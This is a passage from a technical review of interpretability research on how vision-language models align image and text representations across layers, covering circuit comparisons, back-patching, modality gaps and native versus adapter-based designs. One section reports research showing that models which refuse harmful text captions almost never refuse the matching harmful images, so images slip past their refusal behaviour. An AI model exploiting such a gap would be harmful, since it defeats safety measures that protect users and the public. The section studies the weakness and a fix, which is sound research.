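| Recalling a fact about a person or landmark | 73.5 / 68.1 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 |
| Judging a scene as happy, sad or neutral | 97.4 / 92.6 | 98.3 / 69.7 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Accuracy was higher with text in 13 of the 15 cases, and text's average lead across all 15 was 12.7 points. The two versions aren't perfectly equivalent, because the text version of the fact task names the athlete, while the image version requires the model to recognise a face first.

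Nikankin and colleagues compared circuits to find out whether a model solves both versions in the same way. A circuit is a small set of components that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. Each component is an attention head or a single unit of a feed-forward block, at a particular position in the sequence. To score a component, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if that component took its value from a prompt with a different answer. They then added components to the circuit, starting with the highest-scoring, until it preserved over 80% of the full model's preference. This took between 1% and 20% of all components.

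They measured overlap with the same ratio that Shukor and Cord used for weights, rescaled so that random circuits of the same size score 0% and identical circuits score 100%. The average overlap between the image and text circuits was 18%. Overlap was close to zero at the data positions (the image, or the text that replaces it), 12% at the question and 38% at the last token, where the model answers. Even two circuits for the same version of a task would probably not overlap perfectly, so the differences between positions are more informative than how far the scores fall below 100%.

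Different components can do the same job, so the researchers also swapped parts of the circuits. They put the text circuit's question-processing components into the image circuit and measured how well it still worked. They repeated this in the other direction and for the other positions. Swapping the question or answer components did little harm, but swapping the data components was as damaging as inserting random ones.

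The swap is an intervention, so it supports a stronger conclusion than the overlap does: the model processes the question and produces the answer in much the same way for both versions, and the main difference is in how it processes the image or its textual equivalent. The data swap had to be cruder than the others because seven words don't correspond one by one to hundreds of patches. The researchers therefore ignored position and let the swapped components act at every data position, which may have caused some of the damage.

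### Similar after the image has been read

Nikankin and colleagues then measured how similar the image tokens were to the text version at each layer. They took each image token's highest cosine similarity with any data token in the text version at that layer, and averaged these values. The score rose with depth in all three models, though in Gemma-3 it was already high for most of the network. The score wasn't compared with a mismatched baseline, so part of the rise could reflect the two modalities' cones moving closer together rather than a better match in meaning.

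The claim that the rise comes too late also depends on when other positions read the image, which interventions have tested. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced part of the computation at image positions with average values in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-Next models. Accuracy dropped little when the replacement covered only the first few or the last few layers, but much more when it extended into the middle. The swaps in *Process then Retrieve* gave similar results for PaliGemma. Using early image states in the late layers shifted the output distribution by only 0.20 on average (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions), but using them in the middle layers shifted it by 0.89. Swapping the text tokens' late states shifted it by 34.2.

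### Copying later states into earlier layers

Back-patching makes the later image states available before the text tokens have finished reading. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an image and a question, and store the image tokens' hidden states at a chosen source layer.
2. Run the model again on the same input. At an earlier target layer, replace the image tokens' hidden states with the stored ones.
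3. Let the model continue from there and answer. The text tokens now read the replaced states, and the layers after the target process those states a second time.
4. Repeat with other source and target layers, copying one, three or five consecutive layers at once, and keep the combination with the highest accuracy.

The best combinations raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 points, which Nikankin and colleagues say is about 32% of the gap between images and text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points at judging scenes, and without that case the average would be about 3.7. Gains on factual recall ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points.

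These are the best source and target layers for each task:

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 20 → 15 | 28 → 23 | 36 → 5 |
| Arithmetic | 11 → 7 | 37 → 10 | 32 → 5 |
| Colour of an object | 18 → 15 | 32 → 22 | 34 → 24 |
| Factual recall | 11 → 6 | 32 → 18 | 34 → 20 |
| Happy, sad or neutral | 15 → 5 | 37 → 19 | 23 → 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues think their results on Gemma-3 confirm their explanation. Its image tokens resemble text less in the first layers than in later ones, and the three tasks that gained most had targets at layers 3 to 5. Qwen2-VL fits the explanation less well. For two tasks, its best source was layer 11 of 28, which is hardly late and is outside the second half of the network, where they say they searched.

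Extra computation could also explain the gains, since back-patching sends the image through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, which have no image tokens to align. The gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases, but the text versions often had little room to improve. Qwen2-VL answers 99.2% of the written arithmetic problems correctly, so extra computation could add at most 0.8 points. On factual recall, the text control did better than image back-patching for over half of the layer combinations in both Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3.

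The gains should also be discounted somewhat because the search, as described, covers up to 585 combinations in a 28-layer model. The best of so many will look good partly by luck, particularly on a task with only 245 images. On 3,000 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark, where luck matters less, back-patching still raised accuracy by 3.2 points in Qwen2-VL, 4.0 in Pixtral and 4.6 in Gemma-3. These questions have no text version, so there was no control for extra computation. Repeating the copying several times lowered accuracy in all but one model-task pair. This is evidence against the idea that more processing is always better, although repeated copying may also produce hidden states unlike those that occurred in training.

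Back-patching shows that image states from later layers can be more useful than earlier ones when copied into an earlier layer. It doesn't show that they are more useful because they resemble text, since the copied states also differ from the originals in other ways, including their vector norm and the context they have gathered from other patches. A more specific test would change only the part of an early image token that separates it from its textual counterpart.

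### Recognising a glacier too late to recall its country

A delay should harm factual recall most, because language models retrieve facts about a named thing in their early feed-forward blocks. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and the question of which country it is in. If the model recognises the glacier only in the middle layers, the image representation has already passed the layers that would have supplied "Argentina".

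They tested 14 models on questions of this kind and compared most of them with the language models they were built from, which were given the name as text. The vision-language model first had to identify the thing in the picture, and the researchers discarded the question if it failed. Even so, 11 of the 14 recalled fewer facts from images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, compared with 30% for its language model. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% either way, but it had a 14-point gap on factual recall in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, who didn't filter out recognition failures. At least some of that gap may come from failing to recognise the picture rather than failing to recall the fact, although the two studies also used different questions.

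The evidence on timing is correlational. Venhoff and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the pictured object from the hidden states of the question's tokens. In three LLaVA-style models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply from the middle onwards. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high throughout. The image tokens could represent the object earlier than the question's tokens do.

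Venhoff and colleagues recorded the early feed-forward outputs that the original language model computed from the thing's name, and inserted them into the early layers of the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the answers that the language model had got right and the LLaVA model had got wrong. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%. The low figure for back-patching agrees with the small gains on factual recall in Nikankin and colleagues' study, though Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed set of layers per model instead of searching for the best set.

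The 35% is consistent with a missing early lookup, but it doesn't show that earlier recognition alone would restore that lookup. The inserted outputs come from the name itself, so they may already contain the fact. The method also used the position that most favoured the language model's answer, and that answer was always correct on these questions.

Having the model write the name down is a simpler way to let its early layers process it. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to reason in words before answering, Pixtral-12B's score rose from 36% to 48%, above the 45% its language model reached with the same prompting, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell from 19% to 18%. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) likewise found that such prompting had little effect in a Qwen model and only slightly narrowed the difference between images and text in a Gemma model. That paper tested models with contexts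 that contradicted what they remembered about something, and back-patching did reduce the difference on this test.

### The visual integration point

The delay in LLaVA's question tokens raises the matter of when an image starts to influence the answer more generally. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, ran models with and without the image and compared the last token's hidden states:

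$$D_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\cos\left(z_{i,\mathrm{image}}^{l},\,z_{i,\mathrm{blind}}^{l}\right)\right]$$

Here $z_{i,\mathrm{image}}^{l}$ is the hidden state for question $i$ at layer $l$ with the image, and $z_{i,\mathrm{blind}}^{l}$ is the hidden state without it. They computed $D_l$ separately for questions whose answer changed when the image was missing and for questions whose answer stayed the same. The two groups had similar distances in the early layers. From a certain layer on, which they call the visual integration point, the distance was clearly larger for the questions whose answer changed.

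They found such a point in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. It was around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 20 to 22 in Gemma-3-4B. In three sizes of Gemma 3, it was roughly 60% of the way through the layers. It varied little between datasets within a model.

The groups must diverge by the last layer, because the researchers sorted the questions by whether the final answer changed, and different answers require different hidden states. The layer where the divergence begins is more informative, but Long and colleagues chose it by eye for their main analysis. It is also later than the layers where blocking attention to the image did the most damage in other models. One possible reason is that the last token's hidden states regroup by answer in late layers, which would separate runs with different answers long after the image information had arrived. The integration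 point may therefore mark where an answer starts to form more than where the model starts to use the image.

Long and colleagues also averaged the distance over all layers from the integration point onwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this average had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers on a benchmark designed to expose reliance on language habits, compared with 0.15 for the layers before the point. When they made the model attend more to the image, the average distance rose from 0.038 to 0.144 and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 52.3%, but the change in attention could have affected distance and accuracy independently. They also rewarded a larger distance while training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 60,000 examples, which raised its perception score on the MME benchmark from 1,370 to 1,400. This is better evidence that the distance matters because the reward acts on it directly, though the improvement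 is small.

### Information the language model can't use

Timing isn't the only possible obstacle. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, argues that image information may reach every layer and still be of little use, because training on text has taught the language model to respond productively only to the kinds of variation that text contains. The term comes from communication theory, where a mismatched decoder is one designed for a different source from the one it receives. Billa defines the unusable part as

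$$\Delta=I(Z;S)-\mathrm{GMI}(S\mid q)$$

where $I(Z;S)$ is the information that the hidden states $Z$ contain about a property $S$, such as the number of objects. The second term, the generalised mutual information, is the amount that the model's fixed rule $q$ for scoring the next word can extract.

Billa's main visual evidence comes from two models with the same connector design, language model and training procedure. One uses the SigLIP encoder and the other uses DINOv2, whose training involved no text. With DINOv2, a simple classifier could still identify the object category from the final layer in 79% of cases, compared with 1.4% by guessing, so the information had survived all the layers. This result is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

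To test that, Billa removed directions from the connector's output. For each of the main directions $u_k$ along which the image vectors vary, he computed

$$\rho_k=\frac{u_k^\top\Sigma_T\,u_k}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of text vectors and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the image vectors along $u_k$. The ratio is near 0 if images vary a lot in a direction where text hardly varies. With DINOv2, 53 directions had a ratio below 0.5 and carried 71% of the variance. Removing them lowered the model's prediction loss by 11.1%, so they were doing harm. Removing 47 directions that images share with text had no detectable effect. Removing 53 random ones lowered the loss by 5.1%, which is about what one would expect if half of them were specific to images. With SigLIP, every such change was below 1%.

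A lower average loss doesn't guarantee better answers about layout or quantity, because those answers may depend on the removed directions. The effects were also weaker for images than for speech. Information about who is speaking declined by up to 39% through the layers, while information about the number, size and spread of objects in images held steady or improved slightly. Billa proposes training the language model on the neglected property. This raised emotion recognition in a speech model from 17.3% to 61.8%, but he didn't test it on images.

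Image tokens can still affect a model's answers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models on images that contradict what language alone would suggest. Replacing the hidden states of the image tokens had almost the same effect on the answers as replacing those of the whole sequence, while replacing only those of the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of the answers.

Copying image tokens' later states into earlier layers should help if the tokens merely become usable too late. If the language model can't use the directions in which they vary, copying won't help unless the intervening layers have also changed those directions. Both explanations could apply to the same model. The early alignment of centred concept directions is consistent with either, since an image token can share a direction with "dog" while most of its variation is in other directions.

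### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is a behavioural test of how much accuracy models lose when pictures replace some of the words in a question. It uses 1,516 questions from the text-only benchmark MMLU, with words such as "cards" or "gas tank" replaced by pictures, an average of 4.6 per question. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, losing between 4.2 and 47.4 percentage points, and 19.6 on average. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

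Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point in nine models, so longer inputs don't explain the loss. Pictures of the written words lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 7.0 points in seven of the nine, so most of the difficulty is in getting from a natural picture to the concept. The pictures themselves may cause some of it. Two people asked to pick the intended concept from four options were right about nine times out of ten. At that rate, if errors were independent, a person would misread at least one picture in nearly 40% of questions with four or five pictures. Hua and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only questions that a Gemini model could still answer when captions replaced the pictures.

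Training with interchangeable words and pictures can reduce the gap. Qwen2-VL-7B started with a gap of 23.2 points. When Hua and colleagues trained it on extra conversations with some words replaced by pictures, the gap fell to 16.7 points. Training on the same conversations in text alone widened it to 26.8. The study didn't measure hidden states, so the improvement could come from earlier alignment, better recognition or a language model that makes better use of the same image tokens.

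### Refusals that fail on images

An older safety result raised the same issue before researchers had begun back-patching image tokens. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images of weapons, blood, pornography and similar content, and generated a caption for each. They asked models to describe the harmful content, given either the image or the caption, and counted how often the models avoided a harmful response. For content about guns, the rates were:

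| Model | Original language model, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |

After vision was added, the models still refused harmful text as before, but they rarely refused harmful images. To find the layers where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues looked for the first layer at which words such as "sorry" gained more probability than any others. These layers matter for refusal, since hiding the harmful words from attention there reduced text refusals more than hiding them in other layers.

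The first evidence linking the layers to alignment was a correlation. In these layers, the cosine similarity between averaged image tokens and averaged caption tokens was lower than that between CLIP's image and caption vectors for the same pairs. Cosines from different networks have different baselines, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The researchers then added the caption's average hidden state to every image token, five layers at a time. Refusals rose substantially, most of all when the researchers did this in the layers they had identified. The layers that trigger refusals can evidently respond to what is at the image positions. But the added vector came from a harmful caption, so the model may have been refusing because of the caption rather than because it recognised the image.

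In a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that pulled image tokens towards the hidden states of a matching caption at every layer. They did not train it to refuse harmful images. The model, built on the same language model as LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, avoided harmful responses to 30.8% of the gun images, and its scores on ordinary visual tasks were comparable to those of similar models. It also received a related text for each image, retrieved from a collection that included 5,000 harmful texts. That text can't account for the whole improvement, because the model still refused more often than LLaVA-1.5 without it.

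## How the pattern differs between model designs

Most of the models in the previous sections are adapter-based, so a pretrained encoder turns the image into useful features before the language model receives it. Native multimodal models do more of this feature extraction in the layers shared by image and text, and some models also generate images. Either difference could change the depth at which image and text representations become similar, or prevent them from becoming similar at any layer.

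### A dip in the middle layers

Zhu and Wu compared three adapter-based models with three native ones (SOLO, EVE and SAIL). The adapter-based models were Cambrian, which combines CLIP with DINOv2, and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one built on the language model Vicuna and the other on Mistral. Zhu and Wu computed CKA between averaged image tokens and averaged text tokens at every layer.

In the adapter-based models, similarity started fairly high, fell in the intermediate layers and then recovered. In Cambrian, for example, CKA fell from 0.43 at layer 1 to 0.34 at layer 15, then rose to 0.74 at layer 30 of 32. The native models began changing earlier and showed no clear drop, but their similarity also generally rose in the middle-to-deep layers.

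Small samples inflate CKA, but they can't explain the dip. With 500 pairs instead of 5,000, the three scores were 0.47, 0.38 and 0.75. The inflation is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so only about 0.01 of it should remain at 5,000. A test based on the ten nearest neighbours gave similar trends.

The mixture of data is a more serious concern. The pairs came from COCO, VQA and MMMU, a collection of university-level exam questions with many diagrams and charts. If photographs form one tight group and exam figures another, and their texts are grouped the same way, CKA can be high even if no photograph matches its own caption. A dip could then mean that this coarse division became less prominent in one modality. Computing CKA separately for each dataset would show whether the mixture explains the pattern.

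Zhu and Wu also compared each modality with its own initial state. In the adapter-based models, text tokens changed early and settled in the middle layers, while image tokens stayed close to their initial state and changed later. In the native models, image tokens moved away from their initial state much sooner. Text tokens changed differently in each native model. In SOLO, for example, their similarity to the initial state dropped sharply and then recovered.

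This order suggests an explanation for the dip. At the input, the average text token mostly records which words the caption contains. CLIP has learnt to distinguish images by their captions, so photographs of the same objects may have similar averages in both modalities. The early layers then reorganise the text representations while the image tokens barely change, so the two patterns diverge. They become similar again once the image tokens change too. This would also explain Zhu and Wu's finding that the level of early similarity depended on the vision encoder.

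### Can the middle be both shared and dissimilar?

A dip in the middle layers does not necessarily contradict the semantic hub hypothesis, because the studies compare different vectors. Palacios and colleagues' main evidence for shared representations in the middle layers comes from the last token of each prompt, not from averaged patches and caption words. Wu and colleagues' condition for a hub is relative, so it can hold even while overall similarity falls.

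The comparison most similar to Zhu and Wu's is by Palacios and colleagues, who averaged image and caption tokens in LLaVA-7B. They found no dip. The match improved from the early to the middle layers and was by far the best in the late layers. The late rise is more certain than the dip, because both studies found the strongest match between averaged tokens near the end, even though they used different measures and one ran the caption separately.

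### What image tokens attend to

In the five models compared, the median share of attention from image tokens to text across layers 8 to 15 was 0.30 to 0.61 higher than the share from text tokens to the image. Whether this means that image tokens drew information from the caption depends on the order of the prompt, which Zhu and Wu do not state.

Image and text tokens attended to each other, so under a causal mask, text must have come both before and after the image. If the caption came last, as in an ordinary LLaVA prompt, the only text the image tokens could attend to was the opening text, such as a system message.

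The concentration of attention fits this reading. Zhu and Wu measured it with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. The median for image-to-text attention was 0.05 to 0.19 in the adapter-based models, 0.30 in SOLO and 0.50 in EVE. Image tokens in the adapter-based models therefore attended to very few text tokens, and if the caption came last, none of those tokens can have been caption words.

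When Zhu and Wu masked these heavily attended text tokens, scores on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in the image, fell by 43 to 50 points in the adapter-based models and by 31 to 35 in EVE and SOLO. But all the masked models scored between 36 and 54, below the score of about 67 they would get by always answering "yes", since half of the correct answers are "yes". Masking may therefore have disrupted the models generally. A comparison with equally attended tokens in a text-only task would help rule this out.

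### Noise in early and late layers

A test with random noise gives better evidence that the designs differ. Zhu and Wu added it to the hidden states in either the early or the late layers and measured accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images:

| Model | Design | No noise | Noise in layers 0–7 | Noise in layers 16–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | Adapter-based | 66.5 | 53.1 | 46.7 |
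| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | Adapter-based | 66.5 | 53.4 | 47.0 |
| Cambrian | Adapter-based | 75.9 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| SAIL | Native | 70.1 | 49.5 | 58.6 |
| EVE | Native | 52.3 | 29.9 | 38.6 |
| SOLO | Native | 67.7 | 43.6 | 56.8 |

Late noise did more damage than early noise in every adapter-based model and less in every native one. The late range has twice as many layers in all six models, so its size can't explain the reversal. The choice between Vicuna and Mistral doesn't seem to matter either, since the two LLaVA models gave almost identical results.

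Vector length might explain part of the difference between designs. LLaVA-style connectors produce image tokens with long vectors, which noise of a fixed size would barely disturb, especially in the early layers. Scaling the noise to each vector's length would remove this advantage.

The results also don't show that native models match images with words earlier, because the early layers handle different stages of vision in the two designs. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image has already passed through CLIP before layer 1, whereas a model without a pretrained encoder has to detect edges, textures and objects in the shared layers. Noise in its early layers would damage that visual processing even if no image token resembled a word.

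A dimensionality test counted the directions needed to capture 70% of the variance in each modality. In Cambrian, the count for image tokens stayed low and stable until around the middle of the model and then rose. In EVE, it began to rise earlier. Thresholds of 50%, 60% and 80% gave the same trends. A rise in the count means that image representations are becoming more varied, which may happen without their becoming more similar to text representations.

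### Three ways to add an image

Zhu and Wu acknowledge that they couldn't hold everything else constant, because the two designs have such different training procedures. Suharitdamrong and colleagues came much closer by training three versions of the same model. All had the same language model, vision encoder (SigLIP 2), type of connector, number of image tokens and training data. They differed in how the image reached the text:

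- **In-sequence:** image tokens enter at the first layer alongside the text and pass through every layer.
- **Cross-attention:** extra blocks between the layers let text tokens draw on image features, and learnt gates control how much they take.
- **Attention-only:** image features join the keys and values of the existing attention blocks, so text can attend to them, but the layers never update them.

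In the in-sequence version, image tokens changed smoothly from layer to layer. Text changed most in the early layers, and image tokens changed most in the later ones. Zhu and Wu found the same order in adapter-based models. In the other two versions, the image features changed abruptly between layers because each layer had its own connector.

In the three-dimensional projection discussed earlier, which comes from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, only the in-sequence version's image tokens merged with text in the final layers. The injected features stayed apart, which is unsurprising because changes made in one layer did not carry over to the next.

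A model can evidently make good use of image features that never merge with text. The image features in the attention-only version remained separate from text, yet it scored close to the in-sequence version on most kinds of task. The main exceptions were videos and reading text in images.

Late merging may not explain the exceptions either. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that it helps a model read text in images, but their experiment points to visual detail in the middle layers. They removed the finest spatial variation from the image features in one quarter of the layers at a time. This harmed the in-sequence version most, mainly on tasks with text and charts, and mainly when applied to the two middle quarters. If merging in the final layers were the main advantage, we would expect removing detail there to do at least as much harm.

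The three versions trained for the same number of passes through the data, but the in-sequence version used far more computation because its image tokens went through every attention and feed-forward block. Longer training might therefore narrow the performance gap, but Suharitdamrong and colleagues expect the differences in representation to remain, since they result from the architecture.

### Models that also generate images

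In models that learn to generate images as well as text, the representations of the two may never merge. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, which learnt both from scratch. Both models convert images into discrete codes with a VQ-GAN, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and predict these codes in the same way as words. Serra and colleagues' category is narrower than Zhu and Wu's native models because it includes only models that were trained from scratch and can generate images.

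In both sizes of Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between image and text tokens, measured on 10,000 photographs with captions, stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it started at about 0.2, but it fell to 0 in Emu3's last layers and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA's.

These are raw cosines, so the rise in LLaVA might come from a component that all its late hidden states share. A second test is more convincing. Serra and colleagues grouped nearby tokens into clusters in the full space and calculated a homogeneity score:

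$$h=1-\frac{H(\text{modality}\mid\text{cluster})}{H(\text{modality})}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 1 if every cluster contains only one modality, and 0 if knowing a token's cluster reveals nothing about its modality. It was 1 throughout Chameleon and Emu3. In LLaVA, it fell from almost 1 to about 0.6. This drop supports the late merging that Suharitdamrong and colleagues saw in their projection, but a score of 0.6 means that a token's cluster still reveals a lot about its modality.

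Separate clusters don't rule out shared concepts, so this result is compatible with the caption matching that Wu and colleagues found in Chameleon.

### A single token that carries the image

If image and text stay so far apart, information about the picture must still reach the words somehow. In Chameleon and Emu3, much of it passes through a single token that marks the end of the image. Serra and colleagues prevented text tokens from attending to this token, and then to all the other image tokens instead:

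| Model and test | Intact | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Without the end-of-image token, Chameleon lost most of its ability to write captions for COCO images, whereas LLaVA didn't need that token at all. In Emu3, the token mattered most for captions, but the other tokens mattered slightly more for VQAv2 questions.

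Serra and colleagues then copied the end-of-image token's hidden state from a photograph of one animal into the run for another. Chameleon preferred the copied animal's name in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%, but the change had no measurable effect on LLaVA. The effect rose sharply after a normalised depth of about 0.3. By that depth, the token contained enough information about the animal to determine the answer.

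In Chameleon, ordinary image tokens gradually lost information about the object after layer 10, while the end-of-image token kept it. A layer profile based on averaged image tokens could therefore make this information seem to disappear, even though the model has moved it to the end-of-image token. Counting the end-of-image token as text could also change the result.

Fine-tuning can remove the bottleneck. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text. The models learnt to pass image information through other tokens and came close to their normal performance. Measuring the clusters again after this training would show whether the bottleneck can disappear while image and text representations remain separate.

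### Why Chameleon and Emu3 stay separate

Serra and colleagues propose three causes: the task of generating images, training from scratch and the use of low-level image codes. Their other models help to narrow these down:

| Model | Generates images | Starts from a text-only language model | Image features | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Yes | No | VQ-GAN codes | Separate |
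| Janus | Yes | Yes | SigLIP for understanding images | Mixed |
| VILA-U | Yes | Yes | Codes that draw on text-trained features | Mixed |
| LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral | No | Yes | Continuous features from an encoder | Mixed |

Janus and VILA-U generate images, yet their image and text representations mix, so generating images is evidently not enough to keep the two apart. The two models trained from scratch are also the two that use VQ-GAN codes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two choices. A model that added VQ-GAN codes to a pretrained language model would be a better test. Model size could also matter, since the models range from 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, though the two sizes of Chameleon behaved alike.

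Three versions of Emu3 allow a more closely controlled comparison, because two of them started from the third. In *UniFork*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between images and their text prompts. They compared the average of the image tokens at each layer with the average of the prompt's tokens from the final layer.

In the base model, which had learnt to understand and generate images, the overlap between image and text representations rose and then fell across the layers. The same happened in Emu3-Gen, a version fine-tuned to generate images. In Emu3-Chat, a version fine-tuned to understand images, the overlap rose through to the last layer. Both fine-tuned versions started from the same weights, so the difference between them must come from fine-tuning.

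The late layers seem to adapt to what the model has to produce. Generating an image requires colours, textures and positions that a prompt leaves out, which would explain why image tokens become less similar to the prompt in these layers. Acevedo and colleagues found a similar decline in iGPT, which predicts pixels. *UniFork* applies this idea in a model that shares its early layers between image understanding and generation but has separate late layers for each.

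The rising overlap in Emu3-Chat doesn't necessarily conflict with the separate clusters reported in *The Narrow Gate*. Neighbour overlap can rise even if the two modalities remain far apart. Serra and colleagues also used a different version of the model, Emu3-Gen briefly fine-tuned on image-understanding tasks, so some of the separation they found may be left over from its training to generate images. Applying their clustering test to Emu3-Chat would check this.

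### One tokeniser for every input

By contrast, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap No More* that a model with a single vocabulary for all inputs has no modality gap at any layer. They name Chameleon and Emu3 as examples of this design. Their model, One Tokenizer, adds short DNA sequences to the vocabulary of the text-only language model Qwen3-1.7B, and they test it only on DNA and text.

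They define the gap at layer $l$ as the distance between the two modalities' average vectors, divided by their typical spread:

$$\Delta^{(l)}=\frac{\|c_A^{(l)}-c_B^{(l)}\|}{\sqrt{\left((\sigma_A^{(l)})^2+(\sigma_B^{(l)})^2\right)/2}}$$

Here $c$ is an average and $\sigma^2$ a variance. The proof assumes that the starting vectors for all tokens come from the same random distribution. The averages of two large vocabularies are then almost equal, and the gap approaches zero as both vocabularies grow. With $d$ dimensions and vocabularies of sizes $|V_A|$ and $|V_B|$, it is roughly

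$$\Delta^{(0)}\approx\sqrt{d\left(\frac{1}{|V_A|}+\frac{1}{|V_B|}\right)}$$

For a realistic vocabulary, such as 8,192 image codes and 57,000 text tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the gap would be about 0.76.

More basically, the assumption describes a model before training. Training can move image codes and words in different directions because they occur in different contexts. The assumption is false even at the start of training for One Tokenizer, which combines new DNA vectors with text vectors from the already trained Qwen3.

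The argument about later layers also has a flaw. It assumes that the average of a layer's outputs equals the layer's output for the average input, which is true of linear functions but not in general. Suppose one modality has the values −2 and 2 and another has −1 and 1, so both average 0. If a layer replaces negative values with 0, the averages become 1 and 0.5. The argument would need the two full distributions to match, which equal averages don't guarantee.

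In the experiments, One Tokenizer had a smaller gap between DNA and text than models with a separate DNA encoder, and its DNA and text tokens mixed much more. But some gap remained at the input, and the calculation used only the two main directions of variation, so it could miss differences in other directions. One Tokenizer also identified diseases correctly in 99.3% of cases, compared with 88.4% for the best alternative. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because DNA encoders and connectors differ in other ways, and one of the alternatives updated its language model only through small LoRA additions.

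For images, existing models contradict the claim. Chameleon has the required single vocabulary, but its image and text tokens did not share a cluster at any layer. This is better evidence than low cosine similarity, because in so many dimensions even random vectors from a single distribution usually have low cosine similarities.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a difference between image codes and text tokens in Chameleon's vocabulary itself. They subtracted the average vector of the image codes from that of the text tokens. Separate halves of the data gave almost identical directions, with a stability of at least 0.9992 out of 1. If the two groups came from the same distribution, the result would be mostly noise, and different samples would give unrelated directions.

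Removing the direction that distinguishes image from text from Chameleon's hidden states at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on text-only questions about navigation, but not on questions about logic. Removing any of 101 random directions had a smaller effect. A shared vocabulary therefore still leaves a consistent difference between image and text, and the model relies on that difference even when there is no image.

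Adapter-based models also start with a clear separation. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.21 between input tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between image and text tokens. A linear classifier distinguished the two modalities perfectly in every model the paper tested. Every design tested with images appears to start with this separation, and whether image and text representations later merge seems to depend on how training affects it.

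### Which differences come from the design?

The comparisons vary greatly in how much they hold constant:

| Comparison | Held constant | Also different |
|---|---|---|
| In-sequence and injected images | Language model, encoder and data | Computation |
| Emu3-Chat and Emu3-Gen | Starting weights and architecture | Fine-tuning task and data |
| LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian against SOLO, EVE and SAIL | Vector size and test data | Encoder, training data and procedure |
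| Chameleon and Emu3 against LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U | Test data | Encoder, starting weights, training data and scale |

The first two rows support the causal conclusions that keeping image tokens in the sequence allows them to merge with text, and that training for a particular output changes their similarity to text in the late layers. The other two rows show real differences between groups of models but don't establish that native training alone caused them.

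Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) controlled the data more tightly in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. They trained 457 models from scratch, some with a separate vision encoder and some without. The two designs performed about equally well for the same amount of computation. A vision encoder therefore has no inherent advantage when the whole model is trained from scratch, and the usual benefit of an encoder like CLIP may come from its earlier training.

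Some of the models studied used a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several alternative feed-forward blocks. The router had no rule for separating images from text, but the experts still specialised by modality, most strongly in the early and last layers. This pattern resembles the usual three-stage account, but specialisation concerns which weights process a token, and two tokens can use the same weights without having similar hidden states.

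*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found a different pattern in models that also generate images. Text experts dominated the early layers, and the proportions of vision and shared experts both grew with depth. Training on images and text together therefore does not always produce the three-stage pattern.

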